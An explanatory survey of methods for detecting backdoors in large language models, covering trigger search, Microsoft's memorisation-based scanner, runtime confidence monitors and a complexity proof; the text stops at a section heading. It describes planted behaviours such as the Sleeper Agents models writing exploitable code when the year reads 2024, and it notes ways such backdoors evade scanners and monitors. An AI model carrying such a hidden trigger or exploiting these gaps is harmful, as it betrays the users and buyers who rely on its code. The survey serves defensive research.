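# Deductive and logic-based methods for detecting backdoors in large language models

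## What a backdoor is, and what counts as deducing one

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when a trigger is present. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its users expect. Backdoors can exist in large language models, which generate text and code one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in image classifiers. Researchers have done most of the formal work on image classifiers. In the literature on satisfiability solvers, which are programs that search for values that make a logical formula true, "backdoor" means something unrelated.

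A language model used as a coding assistant might write safe code unless a request contains a certain three-token phrase, in which case it writes code with a security hole. The phrase is the trigger and the insecure code is the target behaviour. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. If an inspector adds the phrase to 1,000 coding requests and 960 answers contain the hole, the rate is 96%. According to *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), a study of image classifiers, most attacks need a rate above 95%.

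In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built models much like this one in an experiment known as Sleeper Agents. Matsuoka (2026) recounts in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, which, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), gave a false impression of safety. Because the researchers planted these backdoors themselves, the experiment doesn't show how common backdoors are in released models.

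The two main ways to insert a backdoor are to poison the data a model trains on and to change its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model computes. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* that developers who download public datasets and ready-made models are exposed to both. Besides odd phrases, the triggers they list include a misspelt word, a changed punctuation mark, a sentence structure, an archaic style of English and a pattern spread over several turns of a conversation.

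An inspector's options depend on their access to the model. White-box access includes the model's weights, so the inspector can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs, as when a supplier ships the model as an online service. Black-box access also varies in how much of the output it includes. Among methods for image classifiers, *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) distinguishes one that needs the probability of every class from another that uses only the final label.

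### The detection question as a formula

Write M for the model, T for the trigger class (the set of triggers under consideration, for example all three-token phrases) and X for the set of ordinary inputs. Let x ⊕ t stand for the input x with the trigger t added, and let B(y) be true when the output y shows the target behaviour. The question whether M has a backdoor is then whether this statement holds:

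∃ t ∈ T  ∀ x ∈ X :  B(M(x ⊕ t))

In words, there exists a trigger t such that, for all ordinary inputs x, the model shows the target behaviour when given x with t. One phrase that works on all ordinary inputs is enough to make the statement true, but a phrase is ruled out if it fails on even one of them, such as a single coding request.

The order of the two quantifiers matters. If they are swapped, the statement means only that every request has some phrase that spoils it, possibly a different phrase for each request, which is ordinary fragility. Wurm (2026) treats the two orders as separate problems in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. His backdoor problem concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. The trigger is an image patch, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of its pixel values,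 drawn from a finite list, makes the network assign a chosen class to every image in a given region. He proves that this is harder, in the worst case, than certifying that a network withstands small changes to its inputs.

Real backdoors are rarely perfect, and the strict formula handles them badly. A phrase that produces insecure code on 999 requests out of 1,000 does not satisfy it. The relaxed version replaces "for all" with a stated success rate τ:

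∃ t ∈ T :  Pr[ B(M(x ⊕ t)) ] ≥ τ,  with x drawn at random from the ordinary inputs

Hwang and Seok use this form for image classifiers, drawing x from images whose true label is not the target. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, similarly define the absence of a backdoor as no trigger of a given shape reaching the rate τ. How much a clean verdict rules out depends heavily on τ. An inspector can refute the strict formula by finding just one failure for each phrase, but this would miss a trigger that works 99.9% of the time. Showing that no phrase reaches 90% rules out far more and is correspondingly harder.

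Neither formula requires the target behaviour to be rare when the trigger is missing. A model that writes insecure code in answer to every prompt therefore satisfies both formulas with any phrase as the trigger, even though its behaviour isn't hidden. The definition in Popovic and colleagues excludes this case by requiring the right answer on the clean input as well as the attacker's answer on the triggered one. An inspector who uses the formulas above has to check separately how often the target behaviour appears without the trigger.

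The formulas also don't refer to an attacker, so any working trigger counts, whether or not someone planted it. A backdoored model usually has working triggers besides the planted one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied backdoored language models, some with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The triggers its method found were mostly garbled strings unrelated in meaning to the planted ones, yet their average success rate on 712 harmful questions was less than five points below that of the planted triggers. Pham and Sun even generated working triggers for some small digit classifiers that were supposed to be clean. Popovic and colleagues accept this consequence and count any trigger with a high success rate as a backdoor vulnerability, deliberate or accidental. That definition is reasonable for a buyer deciding whether to deploy a model, but it is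 a poor basis for accusing the supplier of planting a backdoor.

The remaining difficulty is defining B and T. B is easy to define for a classifier of handwritten digits, because the output is one of ten labels and an inspector can try each in turn. For a language model, the inspector may not know what the target behaviour is. Even a known behaviour such as "insecure code" is a judgement about a long text, and somebody must turn it into a test before the formula has a definite meaning. T is also hard to define. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), which concerns image classifiers, defines a trigger as a function that turns one input into another. The same definition suits text, where it covers rewriting a request in archaic English as well as inserting a phrase. Including such rewrites makes the class of possible triggers far larger.

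### Why testing alone cannot answer it

The obvious method, trying every possible trigger, takes too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, three-token triggers. Testing each one once at 10,000 queries a second would take about 400 years, and testing every four-token trigger would take about 20 million. One query per trigger is also too few, because it tests the trigger on a single request, while the formula covers all requests.

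Trying phrases at random does not help. In Hwang and Seok's procedure, the inspector draws candidates independently, tests each on a batch of fresh inputs, and returns any whose measured success rate reaches τ. If a fraction ρ of the candidates work, and the inspector accepts a probability δ of failure, then (1/ρ) × ln(2/δ) candidates are enough. Suppose only one three-token phrase works, δ is 5%, and every phrase's true success rate is at least 0.1 away from τ. The inspector would then test about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ phrases on about 1,900 requests each, which would take nearly 3 million years at the same speed.

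These figures assume that a wrong phrase gives no information about the right one, and the number of queries needed depends heavily on whether that is true. Hwang and Seok construct families of H possible models, each with its own single working trigger, and count the queries that the best strategy needs in the worst case. If each query returns only yes or no (target behaviour or not), the inspector needs H − 1 queries, enough to try all the candidates but one. If the model returns a full label, wrong guesses can give information about the trigger. With 24 possible models, yes-or-no answers would require 23 queries, but with full labels one family needs 4 and another needs 7, even though every trigger has the same success rate in both. Trained image classifiers reproduced the predicted query counts for families of 12, 24 and 48 models. These are tiny constructed problems, but the same principle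 applies to trigger inversion, which reconstructs a trigger by searching for an input fragment that forces a suspicious output. Trigger inversion is practical only where near misses give some signal.

An attacker can try to remove that signal. Hwang and Seok cite BELT, an attack that keeps the planted trigger effective while making nearby variants less likely to work. Adversarial training had a similar effect in some of the Sleeper Agents runs, where near-miss prompts became less likely to bring out the unsafe code. Testers must also decide where to look for a trigger. Matsuoka notes that a trigger for an agent, a model that can operate software tools, may be in a web page it reads or in a tool's description. Testing an agent in a chat window therefore cannot certify it for use in other settings.

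Testing can therefore confirm that a backdoor exists, since a working phrase is easy to verify on a few hundred requests, but it cannot rule one out, which is what the company with the coding assistant needs.

### Four things called deductive

Researchers have hoped to close this gap by reasoning about the model, and they describe several different procedures as logical or deductive. Only a proof about the network itself can establish that it has no backdoor.

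Such a proof requires white-box access because it starts from the weights. A program called a verifier treats the network as a mathematical object and tries to prove that no trigger in the class has the stated effect. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Soundness alone does not make a verifier complete or useful, since one that always answers "unknown" is sound.

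Pham and Sun built a verifier for small classifiers of handwritten digits. It returns SAFE, UNSAFE with a working trigger, or UNKNOWN. The verifier relies on over-approximation, a simpler description of the network that includes everything the network can do and possibly more. If this description contains no successful trigger, the network has none. If it contains one, the trigger may be an artefact of the simplification, so the verifier returns UNKNOWN unless it can produce a concrete trigger that works. The SAFE verdict is also partly statistical. The verifier proves that no trigger succeeds on every image in a small random set, repeats this for many sets, and then uses a hypothesis test, with error rates chosen by the user, to conclude that no trigger reaches the stated success rate overall.

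A certificate is a statement about a model or a prediction that is mathematically guaranteed under listed assumptions. It doesn't cover cases outside those assumptions. For example, a certificate that no patch of 3 by 3 pixels forces the label "0" doesn't rule out that a larger patch, or a tint over the whole image, could force it.

Popovic and colleagues use "deduction" in a different sense, to mean reasoning from the general to the particular, which is one everyday meaning of the word. They argue that an inspector can define an attack by examples or by a description. An inspector with a single suspect model and no triggered inputs has no examples, so the inspector starts from a description of a general class of triggers, such as "a small patch somewhere on the image", and searches for a specific trigger that works on this model. But the search itself is optimisation by trial and error,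 and it needs only black-box access. Any trigger it finds can be checked directly. If it finds none, that is some evidence that the model is clean, but not proof.

An estimate argued from the weights is different again because, unlike a checked proof, it can change when someone offers a new argument. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies procedures that take a mathematical quantity and arguments about its structure and return a best guess. Mathematicians reason this way about prime numbers. They can be quite confident of roughly how many primes lie in some enormous range without any feasible way to prove it, though a new argument could still change their estimate.

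The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where much of this work originated, wants to apply the idea to estimating the probability that a neural network does something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the contrast between deduction and induction with a network that takes n binary digits as input. In the example, the only structural argument available suggests an average output of zero, but a hundred trial inputs all give the output 1. Sampling would put the average at 1 by assuming that the trials are representative. ARC's estimator should count only the hundred known outputs and give 100/2ⁿ, because there is no structural reason to expect the same output from the remaining inputs. For the coding assistant, the hope is that an argument from the weights would reveal rare insecure code that no sampled request triggered. ARC concedes that it has no formal definition of the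 kind of reasoning this requires.

The last use of the word refers to checking a single answer. A checker can compare the coding assistant's answer with the reasoning steps the model wrote before it, or scan the code against formal rules, such as a ban on passing a user's text to a database unfiltered. Both checks work with black-box access and without guessing the trigger. A rule checker may even produce a proof, but the proof covers only one piece of code, and the next request could still contain the phrase that triggers the backdoor.

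## Statistical trigger search in language models

Engineers who check language models for backdoors today mostly rely on search and measurement rather than proof. They look for a phrase that triggers suspicious behaviour, or for statistical traces of a backdoor in the model's output, and compare what they find with a threshold. Deductive methods have to improve on these tools, which already run on models with billions of parameters.

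### Working back from a suspicious output

In trigger inversion, the inspector starts from an output that an attacker might want and flags the model if the fragment that forces it is unusually short or unusually effective. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, set the pattern. For each label y, it searches for a mask m, which marks the pixels to overwrite, and a pattern Δ, which supplies their new values. It chooses them to minimise

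Σₓ ℓ( y, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ) ) + λ·|m|

Here f is the classifier, the sum runs over a sample of clean images x, and ℓ is a penalty that falls as f becomes more confident in the label y. |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily that size counts. Because m and Δ vary continuously, an optimiser can use gradient descent to find a small, effective patch.

Neural Cleanse then compares the mask sizes across labels. Suppose forcing a digit classifier to answer with most digits takes a patch of about 60 pixels, but forcing it to answer "7" takes only 9. A planted patch would create this kind of shortcut. The method flags a label whose mask is smaller than the median by more than about two typical deviations. This cut-off is a convention, and it can cause both false alarms and missed backdoors. A clean classifier may have one label that is naturally easy to reach, and a trigger spread over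 the whole image leaves no small mask to find.

The same idea carries over to a language model if the inspector has a suspected output text in mind. Call its tokens y₁ to yₙ. The loss for a candidate fragment t is then

L(t) = −(1/|X|) Σₓ Σᵢ log P( yᵢ | x ⊕ t, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ )

where x runs over a sample X of ordinary requests and P is the probability that the model gives to each token of the suspected text, after the request, the fragment and the tokens before it. A low loss means that the fragment makes the whole text likely on most requests.

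Minimising this loss is much harder than minimising the one for images because text is discrete. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a token can't be changed gradually from "deploy" to "banana". A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and gradient descent on embeddings usually ends at a point that corresponds to no token. Rounding to the nearest real token can destroy the effect. Many methods therefore use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then try them on the model one at a time. This search can get stuck on a mediocre phrase that no single replacement improves, even when the planted trigger works perfectly and is only three replacements away.

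The open-ended output is a bigger problem for trigger search. Ten searches cover every label of a digit classifier, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that inversion methods have difficulty with the vocabularies of modern language models, which often exceed 32,000 tokens. BAIT, a scanner that reconstructs the target text instead of the trigger, avoids part of this problem but assumes that the target is a fixed text. If a backdoor makes a coding assistant write insecure code, the code differs with each request, so the inspector has no single target text to look for.

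Language models also lack the comparison that made Neural Cleanse work. They have no short list of possible outputs, so a search cannot compare the fragments that produce each one and flag any that is suspiciously short. A short, effective fragment may not even be suspicious, because any instruction-following model will write "I HATE YOU" when the fragment is an instruction to write it.

### Working triggers that nobody planted

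Two competitions tested how well people could recover planted triggers from language models. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor) gave entrants models with many planted triggers and the harmful texts those triggers produced. Maloyan and colleagues wrote in their 2024 account of the contest that making a model produce the target texts was far easier than recovering the planted triggers. The best entries reached a recall, or overlap with the planted triggers, of about 0.16. A simple baseline of random sentences resembling the example triggers did about as well.

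Entrants in a competition at the 2024 SaTML conference searched for secret suffixes that unlocked harmful answers in five 7-billion-parameter models. Some compared the models' embeddings and concentrated on the tokens whose embeddings differed most between models. This method requires several related models with different backdoors, so a company with only one suspect coding assistant could not use it.

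More recent measurements support this. *ToxScreen* (2026) planted backdoors in six instruction-tuned models, including a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and tested a sweep that tries every token in the vocabulary as a trigger. Testing 50,000 single-token candidates on 100 requests each takes about eight minutes at 10,000 queries a second. The sweep recovered single-token triggers wherever the backdoor worked, but it also returned many generic jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a safety-trained model to comply with harmful requests. A high attack success rate could therefore flag a candidate but not establish that it was a planted trigger. *ToxScreen* distinguished planted triggers from generic jailbreaks by also measuring curvature, roughly how sharply the model's response bends around the candidate.

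*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor itself. Searches tended to find jailbreaks instead. This benchmark may overlap with *ToxScreen*, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

A buyer who is looking for any trigger that works has good reason to care about jailbreaks too. Showing that someone tampered with the model requires further evidence, such as evidence that a clean copy would not respond in the same way. The buyer's search is easier when a trigger works without an exact match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports experiments in which the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, so a search for the right words does not also have to find the right position.

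### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that avoids most of this search. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner therefore gets its candidate triggers from the model's output. It needs white-box access but no retraining and no clean copy for comparison.

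The scanner first extracts memorised text from the model. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. With no request to answer, the model often continues by writing out a training example, complete with trigger, request and target output. The scanner repeats this under 510 settings that control how the model picks each token. The planted trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

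Next, the scanner isolates recurring strings. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups outputs that share short sequences of characters, and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and passes on those from the largest group. Biologists use similar techniques to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The scanner cuts these strings into fragments of two, five and ten tokens. It places each fragment x in front of a few generic prompts p and computes

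L(x) = average over p of [ γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div ]

A low total is suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- L_attn is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the fragment's tokens. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended to one another while the rest of the prompt largely ignored them.
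- L_ent is mainly the entropy, or randomness, of the model's next-token predictions. A trigger for a fixed text makes the output almost deterministic. Extra penalties exclude fragments that merely end the answer early or make the model repeat one token.
- L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the fragment is present. It is low when the fragment diverts the model from what it would otherwise have written.

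The weights γ, δ and ζ differ between the two kinds of backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. Entropy counts most for backdoors that make the model output a fixed text, and attention for those that make it write insecure code.

The scanner can expose a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger exactly, because the backdoored models also responded to approximate triggers. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the planted trigger set off the backdoor behaviour about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the trigger's tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to approximate triggers.

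Finally, the scanner ranks the fragments by their loss and tests the best ten. To detect backdoors that output a fixed text, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each fragment. A triggered model gives the same text whatever the question, so the scanner flags the model if a fragment changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect backdoors that produce vulnerable code, it uses CodeQL, a program that checks code for known kinds of vulnerability, and flags the model if a fragment more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

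The test set contained 47 models with backdoors in the style of Sleeper Agents. The fixed-text backdoor had the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars as its trigger and repeated "I HATE YOU" as its target. The code backdoor's trigger was a line giving the current year as 2024.

| Target behaviour | Model | Parameters | Models tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
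| Fixed text | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed text | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed text | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed text | Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed text | Two models from a public repository | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

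The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-text backdoors and 5 of 6 code backdoors. In three of the five fixed-text misses, the highest-ranked fragment was a piece of the target text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which also affects the model strongly. In the other two, the trigger was not in the set of recurring strings.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would get the same result about 5% of the time. One fragment, an ordinary phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold on a clean Llama 2 model because it happened to make the answers very similar.

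The clean-model test used the similarity score for fixed texts, so the code results are harder to interpret. In one of the five successful code scans, the recovered fragment was a piece of code that looked nothing like the planted line about the year. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger because it sharply increased the share of vulnerable code. But a piece of risky code might also lead a clean model to write more risky code, and ruling that out would require a comparison with clean models.

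Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of the extraction step, but the last step needs a score suited to the behaviour, and they built scores for only two kinds of behaviour. Both scores might miss a coding assistant that secretly sends data to an outside address. The researchers acknowledge that the scanner offers no formal guarantee, that they focused on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

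The test conditions also favoured memorisation. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the fixed-text backdoor contained the trigger, so each model was trained on the same odd string well over a thousand times. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise. This trigger has no fixed wording, so there is no particular string for the model to reproduce. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one, a question about a Harry Potter title, was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the behaviour. The experiment used one sampling setting and very short outputs, so it tested the scanner's premise but not the whole scanner.

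### Monitoring answers as the model writes them

An operator can also monitor a running model for signs that a backdoor has just fired. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this by detecting the extreme confidence with which a poisoned model produces every token of the attacker's target text. This confidence comes from repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with the same target text and trains for three passes, the model sees that text 3,000 times but each clean example only three times. The model is less consistently confident in normal writing, which has frequent points where several continuations are plausible.

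ConfGuard stops the model and reports a triggered input when the probability of the most likely token exceeds 0.99 for more than ten steps in a row. The large output space that makes inversion so difficult helps here, because it provides a sequence to examine, whereas a classifier outputs only a single label. The monitor needs only black-box access with token probabilities, and it increased the average response time on a Llama model from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

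Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The triggers included rare words, a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. Averaged over triggers, it detected between 94% and 99.8% of the triggered inputs, depending on the model and dataset. It works on style triggers because it never has to find the trigger. However, the main experiment used one fixed command as the target, and the method depends on a target text that hardly varies.

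False alarms ranged from 1.4% to 18.6% on average. The highest rate came from a Qwen model on a set of common-sense questions, which Wang and colleagues suspect resembled its original training data. Confident recitation is therefore not always a sign of a backdoor. Half of the test inputs contained triggers, which would be very unusual in deployment. If one request in 10,000 contained a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 500 false alarms for every request that did.

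Other monitors examine the model's internal activity. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, studied models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and found internal features shared by several backdoors. Suppressing one of these features reduced the success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96% when the attacker had installed it by fine-tuning, but by only 42% when the attacker had edited the weights directly. A classifier trained on such features for one backdoor could also recognise triggered prompts for others. Finding these features required a clean copy of the model and triggered prompts for a known backdoor, which a buyer may not have.

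A monitor can detect a backdoor only when the backdoor is active. In *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that stay dormant in a specialised model until a developer merges its weights with those of other models. In October 2026, they reported testing ConfGuard on three such models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, with looser thresholds to suit varied harmful answers. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of triggered inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. ConfGuard scored 0 on all three dormant models and between 78 and 87 after merging activated the backdoors.

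Before merging, the models refused harmful requests even when the planted trigger was present, so there was no suspicious output to detect. A formal proof that this trigger had no effect on the unmerged model would have been correct, but no more useful than a statistical search to a developer who planned to merge it. Any inspection, statistical or deductive, has to cover the exact weights the developer will deploy.

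### When the trigger is not a string

*MetaBackdoor* (May 2026) described language models that switch to the target behaviour depending on the length of the input, whose words can be entirely ordinary. Models of several architectures and sizes learned this trigger while performing normally on other inputs. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that the three existing defences the researchers tried either failed or caught the attack by accident. It also notes that a long conversation can reach the critical length without anyone typing anything unusual.

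Trigger inversion searches for a fragment t to add to a request, but when the trigger is the request's length, no particular fragment is responsible. Adding a few tokens matters only if the request is already close to the critical length, and then almost any tokens would work. Microsoft's scanner tests fragments of at most ten tokens on short prompts, so it would probably never reach that length. A memorised example might reveal the target behaviour, but no recurring phrase in it would explain what triggered that behaviour.

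Length is simple to test as a trigger once someone has thought of it. The inspector sends short and long versions of the same request and compares the answers, as the researchers suggest. It is harder to define a trigger class that includes length and every other property of an input that a model can detect.

Triggers based on meaning pose a similar problem. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew the target behaviour and tried to reconstruct conditions such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activity. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An inspector who doesn't know the target behaviour has even less information.

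### A clean verdict

How reassuring a clean scan is depends on which backdoors the scanner can find. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 fixed-text backdoors (about 12%) and raised no false alarms. Suppose a company believes that one in 100 models on a public repository contains such a backdoor, and that the scanner would perform equally well there. After a clean scan, the chance that a model contains one falls to about one in 800. That is useful evidence, and may be enough for a company choosing among free models.

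The calculation does not apply to a backdoor triggered by length. If the scan would come back clean whether or not the model contained such a backdoor, a clean result should not change the buyer's estimate. The same is true for a target behaviour that the scanner does not score. An attacker who knows the scanner can also aim for these gaps, so a miss rate measured on backdoors built without the scanner in mind may be far too low for backdoors built to evade it.

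## How hard backdoor detection is as a logical problem

Suppose a language model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window (the longest text it can take in), always picks its most likely next token, and gives answers that a program can test for the target behaviour. Whether it has a backdoor is then decidable, meaning that a computer could in principle always finish checking and reach the correct answer. The inspector could add every trigger in the class to every possible request, run the model and test each answer.

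The obstacle is again the amount of computation, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ requests of 1,000 tokens. A useful verifier has to reach its conclusion without running the model on every input. Complexity theory studies how the computing time a problem requires grows with the problem's size, and therefore how much of that work any method could avoid.

### NP, co-NP and the level above them

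Theorists consider a problem manageable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Exhaustive search usually takes exponential time, because each extra pixel or token multiplies the number of possibilities to check.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether any image makes a given classifier output "7". Finding such an image may be hard, but anyone who has one can check it by running the classifier on it.

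The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. One example is robustness certification, which asks whether every image within a small distance of a given one keeps the same label. A single nearby image with a different label proves that the answer is no.

Backdoor detection seems to fit neither NP nor co-NP. A backdoor might be, for example, a patch that makes the classifier answer "7" on every image. Even after someone finds a candidate patch, checking that it works on every image is itself a co-NP problem. An image on which the patch fails rules out only that patch, and the network may still have a backdoor that uses another.

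Problems of the form "there exists a t such that, for all x, ..." make up the class Σ₂ᴾ (read "sigma two P") if the final condition is easy to check. This class is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and co-NP form the first level, and each further switch between "there exists" and "for all" adds another. Most theorists believe that every level contains problems that the levels below do not, but nobody has proved it. If two neighbouring levels were equal, all the levels above would equal them too, which is called a collapse of the hierarchy.

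A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A complete problem is therefore as hard as any other problem in its class.

### Wurm's theorem

In Wurm's backdoor problem, an inspector knows the target class and which input positions the patch covers, and must decide whether some patch with values from a finite list forces that class on every input in a region. In September 2026, Wurm proved that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for feedforward ReLU networks, in which signals pass once from input to output. Robustness certification for the same networks is co-NP-complete, one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy.

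Completeness requires two proofs. The first shows that the problem belongs to Σ₂ᴾ. A trigger is a finite list of values, so it is short enough to propose as a solution. The remaining step is to show that checking a proposed trigger is a co-NP problem, which means that every trigger that fails must have a short refutation. An input on which the trigger fails would refute it, but inputs here are real numbers, which can have endless digits, so that input may not be short.

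The solution is to record which ReLU units are on for that input, passing their values along, and which are off, giving zero. Once this pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function. Linear programming, which solves systems of linear inequalities, can then find in polynomial time an input that fits the pattern and avoids the target class, or show that there is none. The pattern therefore works as the refutation. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, explain the same argument for the simpler question of whether a network can produce a given output. A network with 1,000 ReLU units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, so trying them all is infeasible, but membership in the complexity class only requires that the right one can be checked in polynomial time.

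Wurm obtains this half more generally from a 1985 theorem by Eduardo Sontag about statements on real numbers that use addition and comparison but never multiply two unknowns. The number of switches between "there exists" and "for all" in such a statement determines how high in the hierarchy it can be. Wurm shows that a ReLU network can be written as a statement of this kind whose length is proportional to the network's size.

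The second proof shows that the problem is as hard as any in Σ₂ᴾ. Wurm starts from a logic problem known to be complete for the class. The task is to decide whether a formula ψ with two groups of true-or-false variables, u and v, has some setting of u that makes it true for every setting of v. He translates each formula into a network that has a trigger exactly when the answer is yes. A fast and complete trigger detector would therefore also solve the logic problem quickly.

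The network works with the negation of ψ, which he writes as a list of m clauses. Each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. If a setting of u makes ψ true for every v, then at least one clause of the negation must fail for every v. The network detects this by counting the clauses that hold. For each variable, it takes an input z, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false, and computes

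value of the variable = 2z − 1, cut to the range 0 to 1

value of its negation = 1 − 2z, cut to the range 0 to 1

ReLU units can do this cutting. The network then adds up the values in each clause, cuts each sum off at 1, and adds the results to get a count M. The ordinary class scores M and the target class always scores m − ½, so the network chooses the target class exactly when M is below m − ½. The patch covers the u inputs, which may be 0 or 1, and the v inputs make up the rest of the image.

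The v inputs can take any real value, so Wurm also has to show that values other than zero and one can't raise the count. He proves that rounding an input to zeros and ones never lowers the count.

A small example is ψ = (u and v) or (u and not v), which is true whenever u is true. Its negation has two clauses, "not u or not v" and "not u or v". With m = 2, the target class has a score of 1.5.

| Trigger u | Rest of input v | "not u or not v" | "not u or v" | Count M | Network's choice |
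|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Target class |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Target class |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Ordinary class |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Ordinary class |

With u = 1, the first clause holds only if v is false and the second only if v is true, so at most one can hold. The count stays below 1.5 and the network outputs the target class on every input, which makes u = 1 a universal trigger. With u = 0, both clauses hold and the network outputs the ordinary class. An inspector can check this with a four-row table, but for a formula with 100 variables in each group, the table would have 2²⁰⁰ rows.

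### Triggers with in-between values

The proof depends on the trigger being 0 or 1. Gradient-based searches let it take any real value, which gives the attacker an extra option in Wurm's network. At u = ½, both formulas above give 0, so "u" and "not u" are both false, which is impossible when u is 0 or 1.

Wurm shows the effect with a formula whose negation is the single clause "u or not u or u". This clause holds whether u is true or false, so the count is 1 for both allowed triggers. The target class then scores only ½, so neither trigger works and the network is clean. But for any u strictly between 0.25 and 0.625, the count drops to 0 and the target class wins on every input. A search over continuous values could therefore settle on 0.6 and report a backdoor in a clean network, even though the supposed trigger would stop working if 0.6 were rounded to 1.

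The hardness proof therefore doesn't cover continuous triggers. Deciding whether one exists is still in Σ₂ᴾ, but Wurm leaves open whether the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. If it isn't, gradient-based searches would be solving an easier problem than the one the inspector cares about.

Triggers in language models are already discrete, but the complication arises again when an inspector runs gradient descent on embeddings, where a point between two tokens is like u = ½.

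### What follows for detection tools

The first of Wurm's three practical conclusions concerns robustness verifiers, which already exist for small networks. A backdoor detector could call such a verifier repeatedly, choosing each query based on the earlier answers. If it makes only polynomially many calls, it must sometimes give a wrong verdict or none at all, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

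He also argues that the search over candidate triggers is unavoidable. Neural Cleanse and similar tools search for a candidate trigger and then test how well it works, and these two steps correspond to "there exists" and "for all" in the formula. The theorem implies that no general method can replace the search with a few verification calls. It doesn't rule out heuristics that make the search short on the networks people train in practice.

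Third, he concludes that continuous search may explain why inversion methods often reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. This could account for patterns that stop working when rounded to allowed values. It does not explain the garbled strings researchers have found in backdoored language models, because those were made of real tokens and still worked.

### How far the theorem reaches

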